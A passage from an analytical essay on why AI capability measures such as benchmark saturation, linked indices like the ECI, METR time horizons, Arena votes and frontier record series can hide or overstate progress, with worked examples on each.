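Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often, with the share rising from 43% of those less than two years old to 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the properties together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives the same gap more weight when m is larger.

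Benchmarks written or selected by experts tended to take longer to reach their ceiling than others of similar age. Benchmarks with private test data didn't noticeably last longer, but the study included only four of them and could easily have missed a substantial benefit. Benchmarks with open-ended answers didn't noticeably outlast multiple-choice ones either. A private test with free-form answers may prevent some kinds of cheating, but neither feature is a reason to assume that scores can still rise.

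### Looking at harder tests

If a ceiling caused the flat line, the same models should keep improving on a harder test of similar skills. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions* (2026) presents Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that its creators built because models had passed 90% on tests such as MMLU. The best model scored 13.4% when the exam came out in early 2025, and by April 2026 the best score was 44.7%, according to Lee. MMLU scores stayed within their narrow band over the same period, so the flat line there is weak evidence about whether the models were improving.

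A harder test can also be too hard, because the S-curve is as flat at the bottom as at the top. With a = 1, a model whose ability rises from four units below the test's difficulty to three units below gains only 3 points. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, note that OpenAI's original GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Tests on which the best models score somewhere in the middle are more useful for comparison.

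This check can also provide evidence for a plateau. Suppose the best score on a well-audited test has stayed near 50% for a year, when the earlier pace would have added 23 points. A ceiling can't explain that. If several such tests of different skills stalled together, and the analyst had ruled out noise and missing models, a real slowdown would become the leading explanation.

### Measuring consistency

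When single-try scores bunch together near the top, testers can still learn something by checking whether a model succeeds every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each model tried every prompt six times.

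The ordinary score is the share of tries that succeed. The strict score is the chance that a model gets all 16 tries at a family right, four on each of its four prompts. If a model was right in c of its six tries at a prompt, the chance that four of the six, picked at random, were all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. This equals 1 for six out of six and 1/3 for five out of six. The family's score is the product of the four results, so a single failure in 24 tries lowers it from 1 to 1/3.

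The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict score, which also showed differences between models more clearly. GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by only one point on a single try (97.8% against 96.8%), but its shortfall on the strict score was less than half as large (7.6% against 16.6%). A chart of single-try scores would have shown almost no progress between the two.

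Part of the extra contrast is arithmetic, because small error rates compound over 16 tries. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 on the strict score, a gap 4.5 times as large. But the uncertainty also grows. If the errors in the two models' scores are independent, the gap is 2.2 times its margin of error on a single try and 3.4 times on the strict score. The strict score therefore separates the models about 1.5 times as clearly, which is useful but much less than the 4.5-fold increase in the gap suggests.

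The 86% doesn't measure how often models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a trial panel had got wrong. They also didn't measure people on the strict score, so there is no human figure to compare it with, though people got 91% of the original prompts right on a single try. Even this new test needed the audit described above. The researchers threw out 115 of the 251 families whose original prompt people could solve, because of ambiguous wording or images, wrong answers, or variants that changed the task.

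### Linking benchmarks into a longer scale

The ECI extends its scale by linking tests through models with scores on more than one of them, using the method Ho and colleagues describe.

Suppose tests A and B both have a slope of 1, and an older model scores 88% on A and 27% on B. Its ability is then 2 units above A's difficulty and 1 unit below B's, so B is 3 units harder than A. A newer model scores 73% on B, which puts it 1 unit above B's difficulty and 4 above A's, so it should score 98% on A. On A alone, the newer model would gain only 10 points and seem close to a plateau, but it gains 2 units on the linked scale, the same as two years of progress in the first example.

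Ho and colleagues did this for 179 models and 38 benchmarks at once, using 1,324 scores. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because such models link too few benchmarks together. The frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), roughly the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5.

Faulty questions can distort a link. If 5% of test A's questions are faulty, the highest possible score is 95%, and the older model's 88% puts it about 2.5 units above A's difficulty instead of 2. The estimate for a model that scored 50% on A hardly changes, because that score is far from the ceiling. An index that ignored the faults would therefore understate the progress between these two models by about 0.4 units, and steady progress would seem to slow as models approached A's ceiling.

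New tests can cause the opposite error. Few models do well on them at first, so most scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think their method somewhat overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The estimated jump for the first models to score well on such a test could then be too large, and would shrink as more results came in.

A link also assumes that one number describes each model. Claude models tend to do better than the method predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. If nearly all the models that took both tests came from one company, those models' strengths would distort the estimated difficulty of one test relative to the other, and the error would affect every model placed on the scale through that link.

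Replacing part of a test creates a similar problem, even when the unit stays the same. When METR expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, it retested 14 models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR calculated a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with the new suite and 165 days with the old one. The difference came mainly from the tasks and from noise, with a small contribution from new testing software. Comparing GPT-4's horizon on the old suite (5.4 minutes) with GPT-5's on the new one (214 minutes) gives a growth factor of 40, whereas the new suite alone gives about 60 and the old suite alone about 26.

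## Checking whether rising scores hide a real slowdown

A test with plenty of room left avoids the ceiling that can hide progress, but it can still hide a slowdown. A score depends partly on a model's wider ability and partly on things that help only with that test and similar ones. If wider ability starts to grow more slowly while the test-specific part grows faster, the score can keep rising as steadily as before.

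Suppose two tests are equally difficult, both with a slope of 1, and a developer's best model starts one unit below that difficulty. General ability rises by one unit in the first year but only half a unit in the second. In the second year the developer also trains for the first test, which adds another half unit on that test alone. Scores on the first test go from 27% to 50% to 73%, a gain of 23 points each year. Scores on the second go from 27% to 50% to 62%, so the yearly gain falls from 23 points to 12.

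### Training aimed at the test

Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and maths. A model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can check the result. Benchmarks are also easiest to build in subjects where that is possible, so a model can be trained and tested on the same kind of task without anyone meaning to cheat. A developer can use a public description of a test to produce thousands of similar tasks without seeing the actual questions.

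Epoch AI gives a similar warning about its own finding that progress has sped up. The three measures that accelerated focus heavily on programming and maths, which companies have explicitly targeted. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

The natural check is a test that no company trains for. WeirdML comes close, and *WeirdML Time Horizons* reports that models' time horizon on it still doubled about every five months between June 2023 and February 2026. This makes targeted training less likely to explain all the gains on other tests. But such a test loses its value once companies start to advertise their scores on it, so testers have to keep replacing it or keep it private.

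Splitting an index by subject takes less work. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* does this with an edition of the ECI that put GPT-6 Astra first overall, at 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's maths score of 170 was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The overall frontier therefore advanced without any advance in software engineering. One release proves little, but if this happened several times in a row, progress would have narrowed even though the overall score kept rising.

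### Leaked questions

Test questions and their answers often end up online, and from there in training data. If a model has memorized the answers to a share c of the questions and gets a share p of the others right, its score is c + (1 − c)p. A model that would score 60% without memorizing any answers scores 68% if it has memorized a fifth of them.

Fresh questions, written after the model's training ended, remove the part of its score that comes from memorized answers. They may also be harder than the old ones, so testers should also give them to an older model trained before the old questions leaked. If the older model drops from 60% to 57% on the fresh questions, they are about three points harder. If the newer model drops from 68% to 57%, eight of its eleven lost points probably came from memory, and the two models are equally good.

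Keeping tasks private also protects against leaks. About 15% of METR's earlier suite is public, according to METR (2026), so an analyst can compare success rates on public and private tasks of similar length. But only about 34 tasks are public. When success rates are near 50%, the difference between them would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, so the comparison would reveal a large leak but not a small one.

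### Bigger budgets per answer

Many models score higher when they use more computing power on each answer, as Claude Opus 4.1 did on the mock AIME. Suppose last year's model scored 50% at $1 a task, and this year's scores 63% at $10 a task. If last year's model would have scored 60% at $10, only three of the 13 points came from the new model.

Fixing the budget per task separates the two causes. A single low budget isn't enough, because making good use of a large one is itself an ability, and some older models just repeat themselves without making progress when they have more time. Scores at two or three budgets show whether a newer model is better at all of them or only at the larger ones.

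Companies sometimes publish enough data to do part of this check. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes, so longer runs can't explain the gain. However, the times are simulated, and a model can finish sooner by using more chips at once, so cost per task would be a better comparison.

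### Tests chosen because scores are moving

New benchmarks tend to cover skills that models have just begun to acquire, and tests with fast-rising scores get more attention than tests every model fails. This selection can greatly distort the average gain. Suppose ten skills all improve by four points in one year. The next year, five improve by six points and five don't improve at all, so the average gain falls from four points to three. An analyst whose newer tests cover only the five improving skills would report that the average gain had risen to six.

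The remedy is to choose the tests in advance and count those whose scores don't change. Analysts can also run older models on each new test, and repeat the calculation using only benchmarks that predate the models. Lewis's worry about a shared kink in the ECI and the time horizon concerns a similar change in the mix of tests. A long list of tests helps, but it also matters who compiled it. For its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks from Anthropic, the company that made the model.

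### METR's update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's time-horizon chart on 20 November with tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old suite, and with more open-ended ones. The horizon still grew exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months.

That is shorter than the 131 days (4.3 months) METR calculated with the earlier suite, but the difference is not enough to show an acceleration, because the previous change of suite also shortened the doubling time by a similar proportion. The individual horizons are even less certain. They rose by 28% to 47% when ErnestScribbler accounted for people's failed attempts.

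The results were weaker on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, a job its own researchers do, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar", so the first result may not mean that progress stopped. Both findings can be true if a design can clear METR's bar and still not be worth using. A count of useful designs would then have stayed at zero all year while the designs got better, just as scores stay flat on a test that is far too hard. The verbal grades show improvement but are too coarse to give a rate. METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain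 difficult to establish.

METR had seen the same unevenness earlier in the year. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved. On a more open-ended research task, the model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. In November, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks". METR based that judgment mainly on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

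The best evidence against a hidden slowdown is METR's study of how much AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes METR's main estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, AI systems building better AI systems.) METR saw internal data on training and interviewed staff, so it had evidence beyond test scores.

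Outsiders have much less evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public case relies heavily on Anthropic's version of the ECI, which targeted training could inflate like any benchmark index. The assessment makes a hidden slowdown at Anthropic less likely, but readers have to take the most important evidence on trust.

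### Naam's comparison with work inside the companies

Ramez Naam thinks the benchmarks are badly misleading about real work because automatically marked tests favor clearly defined tasks. Naam compares the benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work done inside the companies. An extrapolation from the ECI to METR's scale gives the best models available on 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Naam also points out that OpenAI's horizon grew slowly between June and October.

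According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models also do worse on real tasks assigned by employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original suite. But several differences between the two measures inflate the size of the gap.

The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, not a measurement. In METR's 2025 data, 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, so 26.7 hours at 80% would mean about 130 hours at 50%, far beyond the longest task in METR's earlier suite. The extrapolation is also for the strongest models available. When Naam instead uses the models the companies' figures refer to, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

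OpenAI and METR may also measure task length differently. METR's tests use the time newcomers to the code need. If OpenAI's task lengths instead reflect the time its own staff would need, this could explain a large part of the remaining gap, because METR found a tenfold difference in speed between newcomers and its own staff on its own code.

Then there are tasks that no model could finish, because the request is unclear or the model lacks access to something it needs. This is one of the objections that Naam answers, and it matters a great deal at an 80% success rate. Suppose that 15% of tasks fail for such reasons, whatever their length. The chance of success becomes

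p = 0.85 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon on the tasks that are possible. If β is such that the 80% horizon would normally be h/5, it is now h/25, five times shorter. The 50% horizon falls by only about a third. With more than 20% of tasks impossible, there would be no 80% horizon at all.

A tenfold difference in how time is measured and a fivefold effect from impossible tasks would together more than account for a 33-fold gap, but nobody has shown that either factor is that large at OpenAI. Naam's figures and METR's measure different things, and Naam's may be the better guide to how useful today's models are, because an employer who has to redo a failed task doesn't care much why it failed.

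These distortions don't explain slow growth if they stay constant. A fixed share of impossible tasks, like a fixed difference in how time is measured, divides every horizon by the same number and doesn't change the growth rate. But employees tend to hand over harder and vaguer work as models improve. If the share of impossible tasks rose from 10% to 15% between June and October, that alone would cut the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.2. Four months of progress at METR's pace would raise it by almost exactly the same factor, so OpenAI's horizon would appear to have stopped growing.

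Even without such a shift, a growth rate based on two dates is unreliable. METR's estimates are often uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. If OpenAI's June and October figures were equally uncertain, with independent errors, their ratio would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7. True growth by a factor of 2.2 could then appear as anything from a 20% fall to a nearly sixfold rise. METR reduces this problem by giving every model the same tasks, so many errors cancel out. Errors don't cancel in this way when the tasks are whatever employees assign each month.

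One objection favors Naam. Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI in the range that includes horizons of 9 and 12 minutes. If the same were true of OpenAI's tasks, even modest progress should have lengthened the horizon quickly, which would make slow growth more surprising. But the horizon would also be hard to locate, since success rates would barely change between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks.

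### A lower level, a lower rate and a slowdown

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. METR's and OpenAI's results support the claim that a chasm exists, but whether it is growing depends partly on whether you measure it as a difference or a ratio. If one horizon is 6.6 hours and the other 12 minutes, and both double, the difference grows from 6.4 hours to 12.8, but the ratio stays at 33.

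Even a growing ratio wouldn't prove a slowdown, because progress on open-ended work may have been slower all along. The table gives three invented histories for open-ended work. In all of them, the horizon on verifiable tasks grows from 2 hours to 8 and then 32.

| Open-ended work | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level, same rate | 3 min | 12 min | 48 min | Fourfold each year |
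| Lower but steady rate | 12 min | 24 min | 48 min | Twofold each year |
| Real slowdown | 8 min | 32 min | 48 min | Fourfold, then 1.5-fold |

All three cases show the same figures in the third year, a horizon of 48 minutes against 32 hours. Only the third case is a slowdown, and identifying it requires a record of earlier years. Naam compares growth inside OpenAI with growth on a benchmark. If the figures are right, they rule out the first case, but telling the second from the third requires an earlier growth rate for the same internal work.

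A test on a single date can provide even less evidence about pace. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. That is good evidence that a record ECI score doesn't make a model a satisfactory employee, at least at Epoch AI, but it is consistent with every row of the table.

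Some evidence supports the first row. METR found similar exponential trends when it estimated time horizons in other domains, although the horizons differed widely. Those domains had tasks that someone could score, so the finding may not extend to work that is hard to score, such as choosing a research direction.

To find a hidden slowdown, testers would have to give the same open-ended jobs to the best models of several successive years and have experts mark the results without knowing which model produced them. Say the experts accept 10% of the work from the first year's model, 30% from the second and 35% from the third. If the log-odds of acceptance had kept rising at the earlier pace, the third figure would have been about 62%. With 50 jobs, the standard error of the last gain is about nine points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain a shortfall of about 27 points. If scores on verifiable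 tests had kept rising at their old pace over the same three years, the slowdown would be real and those tests would have hidden it. Companies withdraw old models, so testers should save each model's work now and have the experts mark it again alongside later models' work.

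## Why users and raters may see no improvement

People who use a chatbot every day often report that the new model is no better than the old one, and this can happen even when it is better. The old model may already have handled nearly everything they ask, they may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, or they may care more about how an answer is written than whether it is right.

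### Requests the old model already handles

Suppose 95% of a user's requests already succeed, and a new model fixes half of the failures. The success rate rises to 97.5%, so only one request in forty turns out differently. For someone whose requests succeed only 40% of the time, fixing half of the failures would change the outcome of 30% of requests, twelve times as many. In general, if the old model succeeds on a share s of requests and the new one fixes a share r of the failures, the share of requests that turn out differently is (1 − s)r.

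An improvement on one request in forty is hard to notice, because users don't see what the old model would have done. Someone who sends 100 requests to each model would see, on average, five failures from the old one and two or three from the new one. By chance, almost a quarter of such users would count at least as many failures from the new model as from the old one.

Many everyday requests do seem to be this easy. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) gave about a million queries, half of them real ChatGPT prompts, to small models that can run on a personal computer. On 88.7% of the queries, at least one small model succeeded. The share that the best single model could handle rose from 23.2% in 2023 to 71.3% in 2025. On the ChatGPT prompts, success meant that an AI judge found the small model's answer at least as good as a much larger model's, so both answers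 could have been wrong.

Users don't notice the mistakes a model avoids, and formal measures can miss them too. Arena, a public site for comparing models, used to score AI agents on whether they fixed a mistake after a user corrected them. The newest models needed fewer corrections, but the score did not reflect this until Arena changed it in September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026).

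### Answers that raters can't tell apart

When a new model does fix a failure, the rater still has to recognize the better answer. On Arena's main leaderboard, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used two AI models to check the answers to 2,143 maths prompts from this site. In the 23% of cases where one answer was right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. They made mistakes on discounts and taxes as well as on complex formulas.

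People can be worse at recognizing better answers when doing so takes specialist knowledge. *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with an older model. Physicians had marked some of the AI answers as inaccurate, but lay people rated those about as highly as answers from doctors.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) compared how 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing and 516 general readers judged passages by people and by AI. When the AI worked only from a prompt, the experts preferred the human writing nearly eight to one, while the general readers tended to prefer the AI's. The general readers also barely agreed with one another (κ = 0.08, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the experts agreed more (κ = 0.41).

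In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), further training on an author's books shifted experts' preferences on writing quality toward the AI by 44.9 percentage points and lay readers' preferences by 12.9. The same improvement therefore looked 3.5 times as large to the experts, and a lay panel alone would have reported modest progress. After the training, both groups preferred the AI's writing, and the gap between them had shrunk from 38.7 points to 6.7.

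Ratings can also vary for reasons unrelated to the model. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) analyzes a set of summaries rated by experts and crowdworkers. The experts' ratings separated the systems that wrote the summaries, while the crowdworkers' ratings varied mainly with the article being summarized. A chart of the crowdworkers' ratings would therefore reveal little about whether the systems were improving. Using an AI judge doesn't avoid the problem, because its accuracy depends on whose ratings serve as the standard. The same judge had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowdworkers.

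Averaging ratings from more people reduces individual noise, but it can't remove a mistake that most of them share. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from AI, found agreement of only 0.27, 0.26 and 0.08 between pairs of lay raters on three qualities, and of 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 between two experts on a similar measure. Agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating was 0.53, 0.51 and 0.41, so averaging removed some of the individual noise.

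### Votes for style

In 67% of the maths cases that Jung and colleagues checked, both answers were correct, yet voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. The winning answers were often concise but also often elaborate, so no single style explains the choices. Some votes seem close to arbitrary. More than 1,000 prompts were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner for 79% of them.

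Style can also make a wrong answer more convincing. The raters in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to reward dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. A new model that gives shorter answers and cites fewer but better sources could therefore lose votes.

### How votes become ratings

Arena turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model one number R. The chance that model A beats model B is

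P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The ratings are fitted to match all the votes as closely as possible. A gap of 100 points means the higher-rated model should win 64% of the votes, and a gap of 400 means odds of ten to one in its favor. The gap therefore measures how often voters notice a difference and prefer the higher-rated model's answer, so even a large improvement doesn't widen the gap if nobody notices it.

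Suppose the new model's answer is better on a share d of prompts and equally good on the rest, where the votes split evenly. If voters choose the better answer with probability q, the new model wins a share 0.5 + d(q − 0.5) of the votes. The table uses the earlier figures for d and invented values for q.

| Prompts and voters | Better answers (d) | Voters prefer them (q) | New model wins | Rating gap |
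|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts, experts | 30% | 95% | 63.5% | 96 |
| Hard prompts, lay voters | 30% | 60% | 53.0% | 21 |
| Everyday prompts, experts | 2.5% | 95% | 51.1% | 8 |
| Everyday prompts, lay voters | 2.5% | 60% | 50.3% | 2 |

Ratings have no maximum, unlike benchmark scores, but they can still flatten while models keep improving. Suppose each new model halves the failure rate on ordinary prompts, from 20% to 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%. Suppose also that when only one of two answers succeeds, raters prefer it 75% of the time. The successive rating gains are then about 17, 9 and 4 points.

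A model's Arena rating can depend heavily on the prompts and voters. According to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 1460 on general prompts in December 2025 and Grok 4.1 was rated 1465. On the hardest prompts from expert users, Opus led 1545 to 1440, which means it should win 65% of the votes. Both the prompts and the voters were different, so these figures don't show which mattered more. LMArena chose the pair as an illustration, and most models' ratings changed far less.

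When the top models' scores are close, a few votes can decide which one leads. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) shows that removing two of 57,477 Arena votes changes which model ranks first.

Arena tries to remove the effect of style by adding each answer's length and formatting to its rating model as predictors. This has been the default on its leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena* (2026). The correction covers only measured features of style. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), which applies it to a French arena, warns against reading the corrected ratings as pure skill.

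Subtracting two ratings can also understate the difference between an old version and a new one. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that when voters choose between versions of the same model, the log-odds are 1.37 times as large as the ratings imply. For example, the ratings gave one version of the Yi-Large model a 55% chance of beating another, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes. Voters also called ties more often between versions of the same model (44%) than between unrelated models (35%). Analysts comparing two generations should therefore use the votes cast directly between them, including ties.

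Companies can train models to win users' votes, so votes can hide a stall as well as progress. Willison (2025) quotes Meta's Mark Zuckerberg as saying that the released version of Llama 4 ranked lower on Arena because Meta had not tuned it for that site.

### Blind comparisons between generations

Blind tests of successive models have often produced small or contradictory differences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports that human testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o on 56.8%, 63.2% and 57.0% of queries in three comparisons, equivalent to rating gaps of 48, 94 and 49 points. Mowshowitz's *On GPT-4.5* describes a public poll by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which most voters preferred GPT-4's answer to GPT-4.5's on four of five prompts. Five prompts are too few to rank the models, but the result shows that the difference was not obvious.

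Surge AI, a company that sells training data and human evaluations, ran a larger test of GPT-5 against GPT-4o. Its 490 paid raters held 850 conversations on topics such as life advice and venting, without knowing which model was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of conversations and GPT-5 in 43%. If each conversation counts as an independent vote, the result is about 1.5 standard errors from an even split, which is weak evidence that raters liked either model better. The vote was this close even though raters flagged flattery in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and only 2% of GPT-5's. The test excluded science, maths and advanced reasoning, where GPT-5's gains should have been easier to see.

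Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* ranked GPT-5 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and 21st at high, based on votes collected during ordinary chats and after a correction for style. Scale AI then asked raters to write prompts specifically to expose differences between models. GPT-5 won only 31% of 80 comparisons with GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, excluding ties. Raters who couldn't see a difference would have split their votes about evenly, so these raters must have seen something they preferred in the older model's answers. Their votes are good evidence about what people want from a chat, but they can't show whether GPT-5 was better at hard problems.

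Frequent releases also make progress less visible. A model rated 200 points above its predecessor would win 76% of votes against it. If the same gain came in eight equal steps, each new model would win less than 54% of votes against the one before it, and users might never notice a jump.

### Standards that rise with the models

Users' standards can rise as models improve. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when users cast most of the votes, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

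The voters themselves seem to have changed. Among those the researchers could track by network address for at least a month, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. The data didn't include the text of the prompts, so harder prompts could explain part of this rise, but the share still rose by 1.30 points a month on easy, single-question English prompts.

Across all models on the site, "both are bad" votes rose from 19.4% to 20.6%, even though an average model from the end of the period would be expected to score 78% against one from the start. A survey that asked only whether answers were good enough would have found no progress in 15 months. Asking people to compare a new model with an unchanged old one avoids most of this problem. The same effect could explain some complaints that a model has declined, and Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentions it as one theory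 for complaints about Claude.

### When the impression is right

A user whose old model already handled nearly every request is right that the new one adds little. If most users are in that position, everyday usefulness is improving more slowly, even if scores on hard tests are rising as fast as ever. Similarly, someone who wants comfort from a chatbot isn't making a mistake by preferring the warmer model.

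People mostly ask AI models for things they expect to work. They may have stopped trying tasks that models failed at two years ago, so their current requests leave out the work where a new model could help most. Their impressions are better evidence of how useful the model is to them now than of what it could do for them.

The impressions of enthusiasts who search for improvements deserve more weight. One commenter on Mowshowitz's post argued that people had easily found striking new abilities in GPT-3 and GPT-4, whereas fans of GPT-4.5 had to appeal to its "taste". Another replied that people were comparing GPT-4.5 with improved versions of GPT-4, which made the improvement look smaller. The ECI record supports the first commenter, since it rose slowly from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. But METR's tests placed GPT-4.5 below o1, an earlier reasoning model, so its lukewarm reception was a poor guide to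 the frontier as a whole.

### A test on the user's hardest tasks

To find out whether a new model is no better than the old one or users just can't see the gains, testers can run a blind comparison on the users' hardest real tasks. They should collect these tasks, including ones people gave up on, before trying the new model. Both models should attempt every task afresh, with the same tools and budget. Reusing the old model's recorded failures would bias the comparison against it, because it might succeed on a second try.

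Where possible, the score should depend on the outcome, such as whether the repaired program works or the tax return is correct. Otherwise, experts in the exact subject should mark the answers blind. In a small experiment in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts from a neighboring field deferred to an AI judge more often than experts on the question itself did.

Suppose the testers run 100 tasks. Both models succeed on 30, both fail on 40, the new one alone succeeds on 22, and the old one alone succeeds on 8. The new model's success rate is therefore 14 points higher. The comparison depends only on the 30 tasks where one model succeeds and the other fails. If the models were equally good, the difference would have a standard error of √30, about 5.5 tasks, so a lead of 14 is unlikely to be chance.

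The testers can then show the same pairs of answers to ordinary users and ask which they prefer. If their votes split evenly, the model has improved but they can't see it. If they prefer the new model here but notice no improvement in their daily work, their usual requests are probably too easy to show the gain. If a test large enough to detect a lead finds none even on the hard tasks, the users were right that the new model is no better. Upgrades don't always pass such tests. Microsoft's *Not all model upgrades are upgrades* (2026) reports mixed results from a trial of 150 agent tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and its successor, Sonnet 5.

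## Allowing for irregular releases and unreleased models

Even a good test can only measure the models that testers can access. A chart of scores can therefore flatten while the technology keeps improving, because of when companies release models and when testers score them.

A frontier series is a running maximum, so it never falls. If model i has the score Sᵢ and the release date rᵢ, the frontier on day t is

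F(t) = the largest Sᵢ among the models with rᵢ ≤ t

In Epoch AI's data, thirteen models set ECI records between September 2024 and June 2026. The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 104 days, and the gains from 0.3 to 6.0 points. After o1 set a record on 17 December 2024, no model beat it until 31 March 2025. Then two releases added 4.4 points in just over two weeks. An observer could have reported a plateau in March and a breakthrough in April, although a steady rate of 14 points a year fits the whole period well.

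### Four ways to build the series

Epoch AI built each series in four ways for its study of whether progress had sped up. The usual one keeps only the releases that beat every earlier model. This method can miss a stall, because if no model set a record for a year, the series would gain no points and a line fitted to it would keep its old slope. Analysts should therefore always report the time since the last record next to the slope.

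Record scores also tend to be too high, because among equally good models, the one with the most favorable error sets the record. If errors were independent and as large as those for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring of five equally good models would score 2.3 points too high on average, and the highest-scoring of ten, 3.0 points. More competing models can therefore raise the record slightly without any progress.

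The second version uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. It includes disappointing flagships but excludes other companies' models, and the analyst has to decide which releases are minor variants. Six of the thirteen record-holders are OpenAI models with "Pro" or "Codex" in their names. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 158.7 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, so the choice between them could move the series by three points.

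The third version carries the best score forward each day. Long waits between releases then count in proportion to their length, but a change in how often companies release models can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose the best model inside the companies improves by exactly one point a month for a year. If the companies release it in months 0, 6, 9, 10, 11 and 12, a straight line fitted to the monthly values rises by 1.16 points a month. If they release it in months 0, 1, 2, 3, 6 and 12, the line rises by only 0.72 points a month, even though the underlying progress is the same.

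The fourth version draws a straight line from each record to the next. In both invented cases it gives the correct rate of one point a month, and Epoch AI used it for this reason. But the line stops at the latest record until a new one arrives, so this version can't show whether progress has stalled since then. It also turns a real standstill followed by a sudden jump into a gradual rise.

Epoch AI's main conclusions held for all four versions. A slowdown that appears in only one of them may come from how the analyst built the series.

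### The flat year after GPT-4

In Epoch AI's table, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and no model beat it until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. That September, o1-mini reached 136.6. The record rose by 0.3 points in 50 weeks and by 10.1 points in the next 28.

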